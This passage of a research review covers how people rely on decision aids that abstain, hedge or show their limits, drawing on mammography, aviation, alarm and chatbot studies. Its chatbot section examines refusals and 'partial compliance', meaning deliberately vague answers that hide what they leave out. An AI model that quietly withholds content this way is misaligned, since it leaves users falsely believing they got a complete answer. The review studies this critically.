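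The experiment also had no group that worked without the software. Participants may have missed unannounced cancers more often than announced ones because the announcements helped them find the latter, in which case the lack of an announcement did not make them worse at finding cancers. The experiment is better evidence on how to word a result than on whether people would do better without one.

### Results that stay on record

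Radiologists may be more reluctant to contradict an AI if its result remains in the patient's file. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested this with chest X-rays from 90 people, half of whom had lung cancer. Radiologists read the same images four times, at least a month apart. They had no AI the first time, but in the other sessions they saw "Normal" or "Abnormal" on every image and were told the results would be either kept or deleted. The researchers had chosen the results themselves and made 12 wrong.

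| Errors on images with a wrong AI result | No AI | Result kept | Result deleted | Result kept, suspicious area boxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed (4 images called "Normal") | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| False alarms (8 images called "Abnormal") | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

The false "Normal" led radiologists to miss cancers they had almost always recognised on their own. They made fewer errors when they thought the result would be deleted, but the reduction was statistically significant only for false alarms. The analysis included only five radiologists, so the rates for missed cancers come from 20 decisions per session, and the difference between kept and deleted results is about one decision.

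Radiologists missed fewer abnormalities when suspicious areas were boxed, even on images that had no box because the AI had wrongly called them normal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on other images, which left radiologists with more attention for the unmarked ones. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists had already seen the images three times.

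The experiment may have underestimated the effect of a permanent record because nobody in it could be sued. Radiologists' fears about liability may also depend on what other people believe about AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes research in which people who had learned that AI makes errors were more sympathetic to radiologists who contradicted the AI.

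Radiologists sometimes reject an AI's advice. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), a second reader reviewed a first opinion from either an AI or a human colleague. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had given it. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8 per cent, against 85.0 per cent with a human), because the AI raised more false alarms.

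No published experiment seems to have compared how the same radiologists read the same images when the AI labels them "normal", labels them "uncertain" or gives no result. *AI improves mammogram interpretation* (Radiological Society of North America, 2025) describes a Dutch study of a system in which AI decides cases alone when it is certain and passes the rest to radiologists. The AI decided 38 per cent of cases alone, and recalls and detected cancers stayed at about the level of ordinary double reading. But the researchers simulated the system with past readings, so the study does not show how radiologists would behave if they knew that the AI had been uncertain about every case they received.

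### Three kinds of result in German screening

Radiologists in Germany have used an AI system that classifies some mammograms with high confidence and gives no assessment of others. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women whom 119 radiologists screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each woman's images, and at least one of them used the AI for 260,739 women.

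The AI labelled 57 per cent of examinations "normal", and radiologists could see this label in the case list before opening an examination. For another 1.5 per cent, it prepared a warning that appeared only if the radiologist had judged the images unsuspicious. The remaining 42 per cent had neither because the AI was not confident about them, so the missing label was a form of abstention.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000, compared with 38.3 without AI, a difference that was not statistically significant.

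The adjustment matters because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI. Some used the AI software to open examinations it had labelled normal, then switched to another program for the rest, partly because the AI software at first could not enlarge all four images together. This left more of the women with cancer in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving the most weight to examinations that were about as likely to be read with AI as without it, given the AI's result and the pair of radiologists.

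The adjustment increased the apparent gain in detection. In the raw data, the detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without. The raw recall rate was also higher with AI (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000), but after adjustment it was lower. The finding that AI did not increase recalls therefore depends on the statistical model. The model is supported by its estimate of almost no effect for a placebo intervention, as expected, and by similar results from other methods of adjustment.

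| AI's result | Share of examinations in the AI group | Median reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled normal | 59.4% | 16 seconds |
| No label | 39.1% | 30 seconds |
| Warning prepared | 1.5% | 99 seconds |

Radiologists spent about half as long on images labelled normal as on unlabelled ones. They may have trusted the label, or the images may have been easier to read. The researchers could not measure reading times without AI, so they could not tell how much of the difference was due to the label.

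Radiologists still sometimes disagreed with the label. They referred 8,032 of the 154,891 examinations labelled normal in the AI group for discussion with colleagues, recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers. The recall rate was 1.2 per cent, slightly higher than the 1.1 per cent for such examinations in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the label may help prevent needless recalls, but these raw figures do not show that effect.

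However, radiologists with AI found fewer cancers in these examinations, 0.13 per 1,000 compared with 0.23 in the comparison group. At the comparison group's rate, they would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20. This difference would be expected if the label led them to overlook some cancers, but it is only borderline statistically significant in a simple test. The radiologists' choice of software could also have produced it. Some had seen the label before they switched programs, so the comparison group was not entirely free of AI.

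For the German radiologists, a missing "normal" label was a reason to look more carefully, whereas a missing CAD mark, as in the British experiment, makes cancer less likely. Radiologists found about 14 cancers per 1,000 women among examinations without the label (including those with a prepared warning), compared with 0.17 per 1,000 among those with it. Reading times suggest that they did look longer at unlabelled images, but these images may also have been harder to read.

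The warnings appeared in 2,233 examinations, and radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of them. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues state that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although a second radiologist also read each woman's images and might have caught some of them. The warning came after the radiologist had reached a decision, so its absence could not directly influence her first reading. But a radiologist who knows the software will warn her about a serious oversight might search less carefully, and the study cannot rule this out.

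Even if the label caused all 16 of the apparently missing detections, the warnings would still have added more detections than the label prevented. It is not yet known how many cancers both the AI and the radiologists missed. Some of these will cause symptoms before the next screening, and Eisemann and colleagues plan to look for them over two to three years. A screening programme could measure the effect of the label itself by hiding it for a random sample of the examinations that the AI classifies as normal, then comparing how many cancers radiologists find with and without it.

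## Simulator experiments on displays that show an aid's limits

In a flight simulator, researchers can make a decision aid fail without hurting anyone and see within seconds whether the pilot has lost control of the aircraft. A screening programme, by comparison, may wait years to find out which cancers its radiologists missed. Researchers can also use a simulator to put trained pilots under time pressure, which is hard to do in an online survey.

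Simulators let researchers test pilots in situations that would be too dangerous to recreate in flight. For example, a NASA study put 40 newly hired airline pilots through a simulation of a 1994 crash near Roselawn, Indiana, in which ice made an airliner roll. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, fewer than half of them recovered. They seemed to follow their training for an ordinary stall but left out the extra steps that ice requires.

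Simulators are less realistic in how often hazards occur. A pilot in an icing experiment may meet ice 16 times in one session and soon expects it. Frequent hazards also make alarms look more trustworthy than they would be in real use. In one laboratory experiment, an alarm caught about 29 of 30 faulty items but also went off for 39 of 70 fault-free ones, so 43 per cent of its alarms were right. If only one item in 100 were faulty, the same alarm would be right less than 2 per cent of the time. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, note that well over half of the alarms in some air traffic control systems may be false.

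Participants in simulator experiments expect failures, so they probably watch more closely than they would during ordinary work. Simulators may therefore understate how much people take the lack of a warning from an aid to mean that nothing is wrong. This matters less when researchers compare two displays, because both groups expect failures.

### Showing where the ice is or what to do about it

Pilots have few good ways to detect ice. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports a survey in which 93 per cent of 386 regional airline pilots said they detected ice mainly by sight. But pilots cannot always see every surface, especially the tail, and they may see very little at night.

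The location of the ice matters because the correct responses are nearly opposite. If ice makes the wing stall (lose lift), the pilot should lower the nose and add power. If ice makes the tailplane stall, the pilot should pull back on the controls and retract the flaps. A pilot who follows an aid that identifies the wrong surface can therefore make the stall worse.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested two displays for an icing aid with 27 commercial pilots. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed what to do. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator that shook the airframe or the controls as ice would. Eight approaches had ice on the wing, eight had ice on the tail, and four had no ice. The aid was right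 70 per cent of the time.

Both displays helped when they were right and did harm when they were wrong. Bragg and colleagues give the stall rates for the two displays together:

| Information from the aid | Stalls |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Accurate | 18% |
| Inaccurate | 89% |

Accurate information prevented about 12 stalls in every 100 approaches, while inaccurate information added about 59. At these rates, pilots with an aid that is right 70 per cent of the time would stall on about 39 per cent of approaches, more than pilots with no aid. The aid would have to be right at least 83 per cent of the time (59 ÷ (59 + 12)) for pilots to stall no more often than they would without it. These estimates are rough because each group had only nine pilots and the approaches with inaccurate information may have been harder in other ways.

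Wrong information did more harm on the command display than on the status display, and more when the pilots were unfamiliar with the type of icing. A status display gives partial advice, since it shows where the ice is but leaves the pilot to decide what to do. This may protect pilots because, while working out a response, they may notice that the shaking does not match the display, but the experiment did not test that explanation. A pilot who simply believes a wrong status display will still make the wrong recovery.

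Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues, whose team included Sarter, thought that a command display might be better when a pilot has to act immediately, even if the command is sometimes wrong, and that a status display suits cases where there is more time or a wrong action would be very serious. A stall is both urgent and very serious, so their rule does not settle which display is better for stalls. The break-even calculation is more useful here, because it shows that an aid that is right only 70 per cent of the time adds more stalls than it prevents, so saving the pilot a few seconds would not be worth it.

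### Showing the aid's confidence as it changes

An aid that is right 70 per cent of the time overall may be nearly always right in some conditions and no better than chance in others. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting trust calibration and the effective use of decision aids*, tested whether it helps pilots to know when an aid is reliable and when it is not. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice. Fifteen knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other 15 saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

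Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

A confidence display can help a pilot decide when to follow an aid. Suppose the aid is right 90 per cent of the time in half of all cases and 50 per cent in the other half. A pilot who knows only the average of 70 per cent might follow it every time and be wrong in 30 cases out of 100. If her own judgement is right 65 per cent of the time, the display lets her follow the aid in the first 50 cases (5 errors) and decide for herself in the other 50 (17.5 errors), which reduces the total to 22.5 errors. She gains nothing if the aid's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, and she may do worse if the aid is most confident when it is wrong, as the intensive-care models discussed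 earlier were with rare conditions.

McGuirl and Sarter gave every pilot the aid, so their experiment does not show whether pilots with the confidence display did better than they would have without the aid. This gap is serious because wrong information did so much harm in the earlier icing experiment. The display's benefit may also depend on quick feedback. A pilot can feel within seconds that the aircraft is still shaking and try something else, but a doctor who withholds antibiotics may not see the result until the next day.

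Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, measured how closely people follow a confidence rating. They showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each. An aid then gave a confidence of 25, 50 or 75 per cent that the image contained an enemy target, and in some trials it gave no advice. The ratings were accurate, so 75 per cent of the images rated 75 per cent contained a target.

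Students reported more targets and raised more false alarms as the aid's confidence rose. They wrongly reported targets in 26 per cent of clear, empty images when the aid's confidence was 25 per cent, 40 per cent at 50 per cent confidence, and 63 per cent at 75 per cent confidence, compared with 36 per cent without advice. Spain and Bliss compare this to automation bias.

But it makes sense to report targets more readily when a target is more likely, and doing so inevitably produces more false alarms on empty images. Judging by the averages, students were right on about 70 per cent of the clear images rated 75 per cent. They would have been right on 75 per cent if they had ignored the image and always answered "target". They would also have done better on the images rated 25 per cent by always answering "no target". So if anything, the students gave the ratings too little weight.

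They also responded to information that had nothing to do with accuracy. Some students had read that their aid was highly advanced and others that it was obsolete, though the two aids were equally accurate. When images were blurred and the aid's confidence was 75 per cent, the first group reported a target in an average of 20.3 out of 24 images and the second in 17.8.

### Alarms with more than two levels

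An ordinary alarm is either on or off. A graded alarm, which researchers call a likelihood alarm system, adds one or more levels in between to show how likely a hazard is. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, tested one with 60 people who played the operator of a chemical plant. Every eight seconds, an automatic system checked a container of the finished product, and participants decided whether to repair it. They also solved subtraction problems for points at the same time.

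Out of 100 containers, the ordinary system showed a red alarm for 68, and 43 per cent of those containers were faulty. The graded system split the same 68 into 16 red alarms, where 88 per cent of the containers were faulty, and 52 amber warnings, where 29 per cent were. When participants could not check the containers themselves, they acted on about two-thirds of the ordinary system's alarms. With the graded system, they acted on 99 per cent of the red alarms and 31 per cent of the amber warnings, and they made fewer wrong decisions.

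Those figures suggest that showing people which alarms to take seriously reduced needless repairs but not missed faults. The 52 warnings covered about 15 of the 30 faulty containers. Participants ignored 69 per cent of the warnings, so they probably left about ten of those faults unrepaired. People with the ordinary system ignored a third of its alarms, which would also leave about ten faults unrepaired. Needless repairs, however, would fall from about 26 with the ordinary system to about 13 with the graded one.

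A second experiment, with 44 students, confirmed this pattern. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared an ordinary alarm with graded alarms that had three or four levels, including the green light. The students knew how often each signal was right.

| System | Signal | Share of signals that were right | Signals acted on |
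|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Three levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Three levels | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Four levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Four levels | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| Four levels | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Both graded systems reduced needless repairs, but neither significantly changed the number of missed faults. In the four-level system, students treated the yellow warning ("potentially too high") almost exactly like a green light. About six of the 34 yellow warnings marked real faults.

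The students were right to ignore the yellow warnings. They lost two points for either kind of wrong decision, so repairing a container made sense only if it was more likely than not to be faulty. Those with the ordinary system would have lost fewer points by ignoring all of its alarms. If a missed fault had lost them four times as many points as a needless repair, the students should have acted on any signal that was right more than 20 per cent of the time. That includes the yellow warnings in the three-level system but not those in the four-level one. The experiments do not show whether people would still ignore weak warnings when a miss is dangerous.

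Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk suspected that the four-level system worked mainly because students treated it as a two-level alarm with a higher threshold. A later experiment from the same Berlin laboratory tested such an alarm with 60 students. It went red only where the four-level system would have shown red or amber, and 69 per cent of its alarms were right. It missed about seven of the 30 faults, while the standard alarm missed about one. Yet the students who used it missed the fewest faults of any group, because they acted on nearly every alarm.

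This favours withholding doubtful advice, because an alarm that missed more faults on its own led to fewer missed faults overall. But the students had only the alarm to go on. The video annotators described earlier did better when an AI also marked doubtful faces, probably because they could check each one at a glance.

Being able to check alarms also changes the value of grading them. In Wiczorek and Manzey's 2014 experiment, some participants could open a picture that showed whether a container was faulty. Those with the ordinary alarm checked 92 per cent of alarms before acting. Those with the graded system also checked 92 per cent of warnings, but they checked only 37 per cent of red alarms and repaired the container straight away for the rest. The two groups made about equally few mistakes, but the graded system left participants more time for the sums, and they solved more of them.

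Not every study has found this advantage. *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* (Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, 2015) reports two further studies that found no benefit of graded over ordinary alarms once checking became more demanding. Wickens and Colcombe found that a three-level traffic alert was no better than a two-level one for student pilots. Wiczorek and Manzey object that the levels in that study showed the distance between aircraft rather than how likely the alert was to be right.

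Most of this evidence concerns compliance with alerts, not reliance on the absence of an alert. The graded systems and the standard alarm switched from green to a warning at the same point, so their green lights were equally trustworthy. Participants who could not check had no reason to repair a container with a green light. Performance on the sums is indirect evidence of reliance, because people who trust the green light can spend more time on other work. The graded system improved performance on the sums in the first experiment, but not in the next one with 44 students or the later one with 60.

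### Announced and silent failures in automated driving

A driver may have to take over from a self-steering car because it signals her to, for example when the lane markings are about to end, or because it fails without a signal and starts to drift. Responding to the signal is compliance, while failing to notice the drift is reliance on silence. The alarm experiments suggest measuring the two separately, because a display can improve one without changing the other.

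The time available also differs between a takeover request and a silent failure. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car travels 30 metres a second, so a request ten seconds before the markings end gives the driver 300 metres. After a silent failure, she must notice the problem before she can respond, and how soon she notices depends on where she was looking. A short takeover time after a request is therefore weak evidence that she would cope with a silent failure. To test whether she would, researchers need to record where she was looking before the failure and whether she crashes after it.

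Displaying the conditions that the system can handle might help with silent failures. A driver who knows that it cannot handle roadworks can treat the first traffic cone as a warning, even when the dashboard shows nothing. A continuous display of uncertainty could also help, but only if uncertainty rises before the system fails. If the system misclassifies a white lorry as sky, the display may show low uncertainty, and a driver who has learned to trust it may be looking elsewhere.

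Some evidence from aviation supports showing people where safe operation ends. *Piloted Simulation to Evaluate the Utility of a Real Time Envelope Protection System* reports an experiment in which 29 pilots flew approaches with an icing failure in a NASA simulator. One group had standard displays, and the other also had cues that showed how close the iced aircraft was to its limits. The cues reduced hazardous upsets. However, they showed the aircraft's limits, not an aid's, so the pilots did not have to decide how far to trust a recommendation.

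### Explaining why an aid makes mistakes

Explaining why an aid might err, so that users can watch for its mistakes, can lead them to rely on it too much. The main evidence comes from three studies of students at Cameron University in Oklahoma, reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003). The students initially considered an automated aid trustworthy. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had an explanation of why the aid might err. The explanation increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when this was unwarranted.

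The same explanation can therefore help or harm, depending on whether the aid is better than its user. If the aid is better, the explanation may prevent the loss of confidence that Dietvorst and colleagues found after people saw an algorithm err. If the aid is worse, the explanation may lead the user to keep following advice that she would otherwise have sensibly dropped.

One reason may be that an explanation describes the cause of errors but not how common they are. Suppose a system that looks for people in photographs sometimes mistakes a tree's shadow for a person. A user who knows this can excuse each false alarm as another shadow, whether 2 or 40 of every 100 alarms are false. The explanation would be more useful if she could see which photographs contain such shadows and check those herself. Otherwise, it gives her a reason to forgive the system without helping her tell good advice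 from bad.

Dzindolet and colleagues studied students whose decisions had no serious consequences, and their explanation covered an aid that gave wrong advice rather than one that abstained. Their result still matters for abstention because it shows that people given accurate information about an aid's weaknesses do not necessarily rely on it appropriately.

### Choosing how to show a limit

Designers can tell users about an aid's limits in at least five ways. Researchers have observed how people behave with some version of each, but the strength of the evidence varies widely.

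| Display choice | Example | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| General notice at the start | "This aid is right in 70 per cent of cases" | Pilots with only this information stalled more often than pilots with updated confidence (McGuirl and Sarter) |
| Notice on the affected case | "The model defers to you" | Members of the public judged photographs more accurately, but clinicians missed more treatments than without AI |
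| Graded confidence | A yellow, amber or red light | Students made fewer needless repairs but missed about as many faults (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk) |
| Stated reason | "Shadows can look like people" | Students relied more on the aid, even when it did not deserve it (Dzindolet and colleagues) |
| Stated next step | "Lower the nose" | Pilots did better when it was right, and worse than with no aid when it was wrong (Sarter and Schroeder) |

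A graded confidence signal has the best support, since it has improved decisions among both pilots and students. It is also the only one of the five that has been compared directly with another, when McGuirl and Sarter tested it against a general notice. But it works only if the aid's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, and users may take the lowest level to mean that nothing is wrong. A designer who wants people to act on weak warnings may have to state the consequences of a miss or show fewer levels. The signal can also be verbal, like the "Cancer Likely" message on a mammogram or a chatbot's "I'm not sure", but words leave more room for interpretation than a percentage.

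The case for a general notice is weak. Such a notice does not help users decide which recommendations to doubt, and students in Spain and Bliss's study followed an aid more readily just because it was described favourably. A notice may still be worthwhile if it names conditions that users can recognise for themselves, such as roadworks or an unusual patient, but none of these experiments tested a notice like this.

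The evidence on displays that state a next step is strong, but it comes from a different kind of instruction than a designer would add to an abstention. Sarter and Schroeder's command display gave pilots instructions for flying the plane, and it did harm because the instructions were sometimes wrong. A message such as "No pneumonia score: check the X-ray and the patient's temperature" doesn't indicate whether the patient has pneumonia. It can waste a doctor's time, but it cannot give her a wrong diagnosis to follow, and it might keep her from overlooking pneumonia. An experiment could add such a message to half of the abstentions and count how many patients with pneumonia go untreated with and without it.

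## Experiments with chatbots that refuse, hedge or answer in part

A clinical tool that withholds a score leaves a gap on the screen, but a chatbot can leave something out of a paragraph without any visible gap. Suppose that someone on warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether they can also take ibuprofen. The combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, and a full answer would tell them so. There are at least five ways for the chatbot to give a reduced answer:

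| Form | Example | What the wording discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't help with that." | That advice is missing |
| Refusal with reasons | "I can't advise on combining medicines, because a mistake could harm you." | That advice is missing, and why |
| Redirection | "I can't advise on that, but here is how to read a medicine's leaflet." | That advice is missing |
| General information without specifics | "Painkillers can interact with other medicines, and the effects vary from person to person." | Nothing |
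| Hedging | "I'm not sure, but it seems that you should avoid ibuprofen." | That the advice may be wrong |

Refusals and redirections are abstentions, and general information is partial advice. A hedged answer still contains a recommendation, but expresses less confidence in it.

Researchers have measured whether people like such answers, believe them and make better decisions afterwards. An answer can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A refusal may annoy the person on warfarin but lead them to phone a pharmacist, while general information may satisfy them but leave them to take the ibuprofen. In that case, the more dangerous answer would score higher in a survey of user satisfaction.

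### What developers say they aim for

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a training method that favours helping as far as is safe over refusing outright. The method penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity and rewards both direct and indirect help. OpenAI compared GPT-5, which it trained this way, with an earlier model, o3. It reports that the method improved safety on requests that could serve either harmless or harmful purposes, and that it made answers more helpful by replacing hard refusals with "safe redirections and non-actionable partial completions".

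A chatbot that gives a partial answer can say that it is leaving out the specifics, or it can leave the user to work this out. Under Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, the model need not explain why it is declining, but it should make clear that it is not fully helping. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a proposal for steering a model's answers while it is running, keeps the refusal and adds explanations and constructive alternatives, so users would still know that the model had declined.

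These documents describe aims, so only tests of the products can show how often a chatbot tells users that an answer is incomplete. A company can also make an answer less complete by passing the request to a more cautious or less capable model. A user who doesn't know about the switch may blame a vague answer on the question, or conclude that AI has little information on the subject. The experiments below did not include such a switch, so they cannot show whether telling users about it would change what they do.

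### People prefer an answer that hides what it leaves out

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, studied how people feel about complete and reduced answers. They asked 480 people in the United States to imagine putting questions to a chatbot, each with a given motive. For a question about how to prevent network intrusions, participants played either an IT specialist protecting a company or someone planning to break into one. They then read and rated an answer that GPT-4o had written in advance.

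Each participant rated eight answers, for a total of 3,840 ratings. Four answers were complete, and the others were a refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection and a "partial compliance", which gives general information without usable details. The averages below are on scales from 1 to 7 and are calculated from the published regression.

| Response | Helpful | Satisfied | Transparent | Frustrated |
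|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 3.96 | 4.11 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Redirection | 2.59 | 2.78 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Refusal with reasons | 2.30 | 2.84 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Refusal | 1.70 | 2.07 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

Among the responses that fell short of a full answer, participants rated partial compliance best on every measure. Zheng and colleagues report that, compared with a flat refusal, it cut negative perceptions by more than half, measured as the loss relative to a full answer. A refusal lowered perceived helpfulness by 3.68 points, while partial compliance lowered it by 1.42. The frustration score fell by about a third, from 5.15 for a refusal to 3.41 for partial compliance.

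Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a deliberately vague or incomplete answer with no explicit refusal. They told GPT-4o not to mention any limitations when it wrote these answers. In the terms used here, partial compliance is an undisclosed reduction, while the other three reduced answers are disclosed. We therefore cannot tell from the study whether people liked partial compliance because it contained some information or because it did not disclose that anything was missing.

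Participants rated partial compliance slightly more transparent than a refusal with reasons, although the chatbot told them that it was withholding something, and why, only in the refusal. The difference is small, and the published regression compares each reduced answer only with a full one. Still, people are unlikely to rate an answer as less transparent if they do not notice that it leaves something out.

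Participants did notice that something was missing, rating partial compliance 1.34 points lower than a full answer when asked how far the chatbot had complied with the request. But each chatbot gave them one full answer and one reduced one, so they could compare the two. Someone who asks a single question about warfarin and gets a vague reply has nothing to compare it with, and may conclude that there is nothing more specific to know.

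The motive participants had in mind made little difference. In the regression, partial compliance lowered perceived helpfulness by about 1.6 points for people with a harmless motive and 1.3 for those with a harmful one. A flat refusal lowered it by about 4.1 and 3.3 points, respectively.

Participants did not have to act on the answers, and the researchers could not confirm that participants kept to their roles. The study is good evidence of which answers people prefer to read, but not of which ones help them decide. A better test would use questions with a correct answer, such as the one about warfarin, and add "I have left out advice about this combination" to half of the partial answers. If the extra sentence made people less satisfied but more likely to avoid the ibuprofen, developers who optimise for satisfaction would be removing a useful warning.

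Zheng and colleagues also found that nine language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used partial compliance less often than other kinds of refusal. Reward models, which score answers during training, often ranked partial compliance lowest. These results may be out of date, because OpenAI has reported deliberately shifting towards partial completions.

### Whether people believe a hedged answer

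Earlier experiments showed that hedges affect how much people believe an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4 per cent of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent of the time when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96 per cent when it began "I am certain it's". All the published percentages are multiples of four, so each may be based on only about 25 judgements, but the gap between 4 and 96 per cent is too large for chance to explain.

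*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A long answer made up of general information might seem more trustworthy than a short one that admits to a gap, though the experiment did not test partial answers.

Making people doubt an answer is useful only if the answer is likely to be wrong or if they then find a better one.

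### Hedged answers to medical questions

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether hedges improve decisions. Their 404 participants each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Most also saw answers from an AI search engine, which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. Four of the eight AI answers were right.

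Two groups saw hedges on half of the AI's answers, chosen at random. In one group the hedges were in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems..."), and in the other they were impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). A third group saw the same answers without hedges, and a fourth had no AI.

| | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with first-person hedges | AI with impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
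| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Correct | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Wanted to use the AI (1 to 5) | does not apply | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

The first-person hedges raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points but made people less keen to use the AI. A developer who judged these hedges by how much people liked the product would probably have removed them. The impersonal hedges had no significant effect on accuracy or on people's desire to use the AI.

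People with no AI did at least as well as any other group. About 93 per cent of their answers drew on their own internet searches, compared with 19 per cent among people who saw the AI's answers without hedges. The AI seems to have replaced searching, which was fairly reliable, although the AI was right only half the time.

A more accurate AI would probably have changed the result. When the AI was right, people who saw its unhedged answers were correct 88.5 per cent of the time, compared with 77.9 per cent for people without AI, a gain of 10.6 points. When it was wrong, the figures were 33.0 and 64.7 per cent, a loss of 31.7 points. At these rates, the AI would improve decisions overall if it was right on more than about 75 per cent of questions (31.7 ÷ (10.6 + 31.7)).

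In the group with first-person hedges, a hedge on a correct answer lowered users' accuracy from 92.2 to 89.2 per cent, while a hedge on a wrong answer raised it from 43.6 to 52.0 per cent. By a similar calculation, hedges help overall if the AI is right on fewer than about 74 per cent of the answers it hedges. If an AI that was right 90 per cent of the time hedged everything, its users would get about two fewer questions right out of 100. These figures come from an exploratory analysis of small differences, so the exact threshold is uncertain, but they suggest that an accurate model should hedge only its doubtful answers. To do so, it must be able to identify those answers, which the clinical models described earlier did poorly.

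First-person hedges may also have made people more careful with answers that had no hedge. When an answer had no hedge, people in the first-person group were right 73.6 per cent of the time, compared with 63.9 per cent in the group that never saw hedges. The two figures come from separate statistical models and are not strictly comparable. If the effect is real, an occasional hedge works partly as a general warning, and people do not simply assume that an answer without a hedge is correct.

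Kim and colleagues also asked people why they thought the AI expressed uncertainty. Of the 186 who had seen hedges, 102 thought the AI had been unable to answer the question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few thought the company wanted to avoid liability, or the AI had been instructed to add a caveat to medical advice. People who believed either of these had no reason to doubt a hedged answer more than any other. The hedges were in fact unrelated to accuracy, so nobody could have used them to identify the wrong answers.

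### Disclaimers, highlighted words and withheld answers

Most chatbots already show a standing disclaimer that they can make mistakes. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared such a disclaimer with two more elaborate methods. One highlighted the words GPT-4o was least certain about. The other gave the reasoning but withheld the final answer.

Four hundred people answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated how many beans or sweets were in two jars. They answered each question on their own, saw the advice and answered again. The advice was right for half of the logic questions. The table covers logic questions on which people's first answer differed from the advice. The last two columns are calculations that assume people would follow good and bad advice at the same rates whatever the AI's accuracy.

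| Advice shown | Followed good advice | Rejected bad advice | Right choices per 100 if half the advice is good | Right choices per 100 if 90% is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 44% | 55 | 64 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 64 | 70 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 57 | 53 |
| With the answer withheld | 58% | 63% | 61 | 59 |

All three methods led people to reject more bad advice. Highlighting words and withholding the answer also seem to have made people reject more good advice, although neither increase was statistically significant. If 90 per cent of the advice were good, people would make fewer right choices with either of these two methods than with unchanged advice. As in the film experiments, frequent bad advice makes caution look more useful than it would be with an accurate chatbot.

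The disclaimer did best of the three methods, which is surprising because a general notice seemed to help pilots so little in the icing simulator. Bo and colleagues suggest that it slowed people down just enough to stop them following the advice out of habit. It did significantly better than unchanged advice (p = 0.04) on a ratio that compares how often people follow good and bad advice. But this was one of several comparisons, and the disclaimer did not significantly improve the same ratio in the jar task. None of the three methods significantly changed the accuracy of final answers. Participants saw the disclaimer only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes.

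Withholding the answer had a different effect in the jar task, where participants had to finish a calculation to find out what the AI would have advised. When the advice was good, 67 per cent of them moved their estimate towards it, compared with 91 per cent of people who saw the advice in full. Many may have decided that the calculation was not worth the effort. Giving only reasons worked well in Gajos and Mamykina's experiment on meals, but there the reason made the answer almost obvious. Users of a chatbot that offers only general principles have to work out the rest themselves, and those who most need the answer may be the least able to do so.

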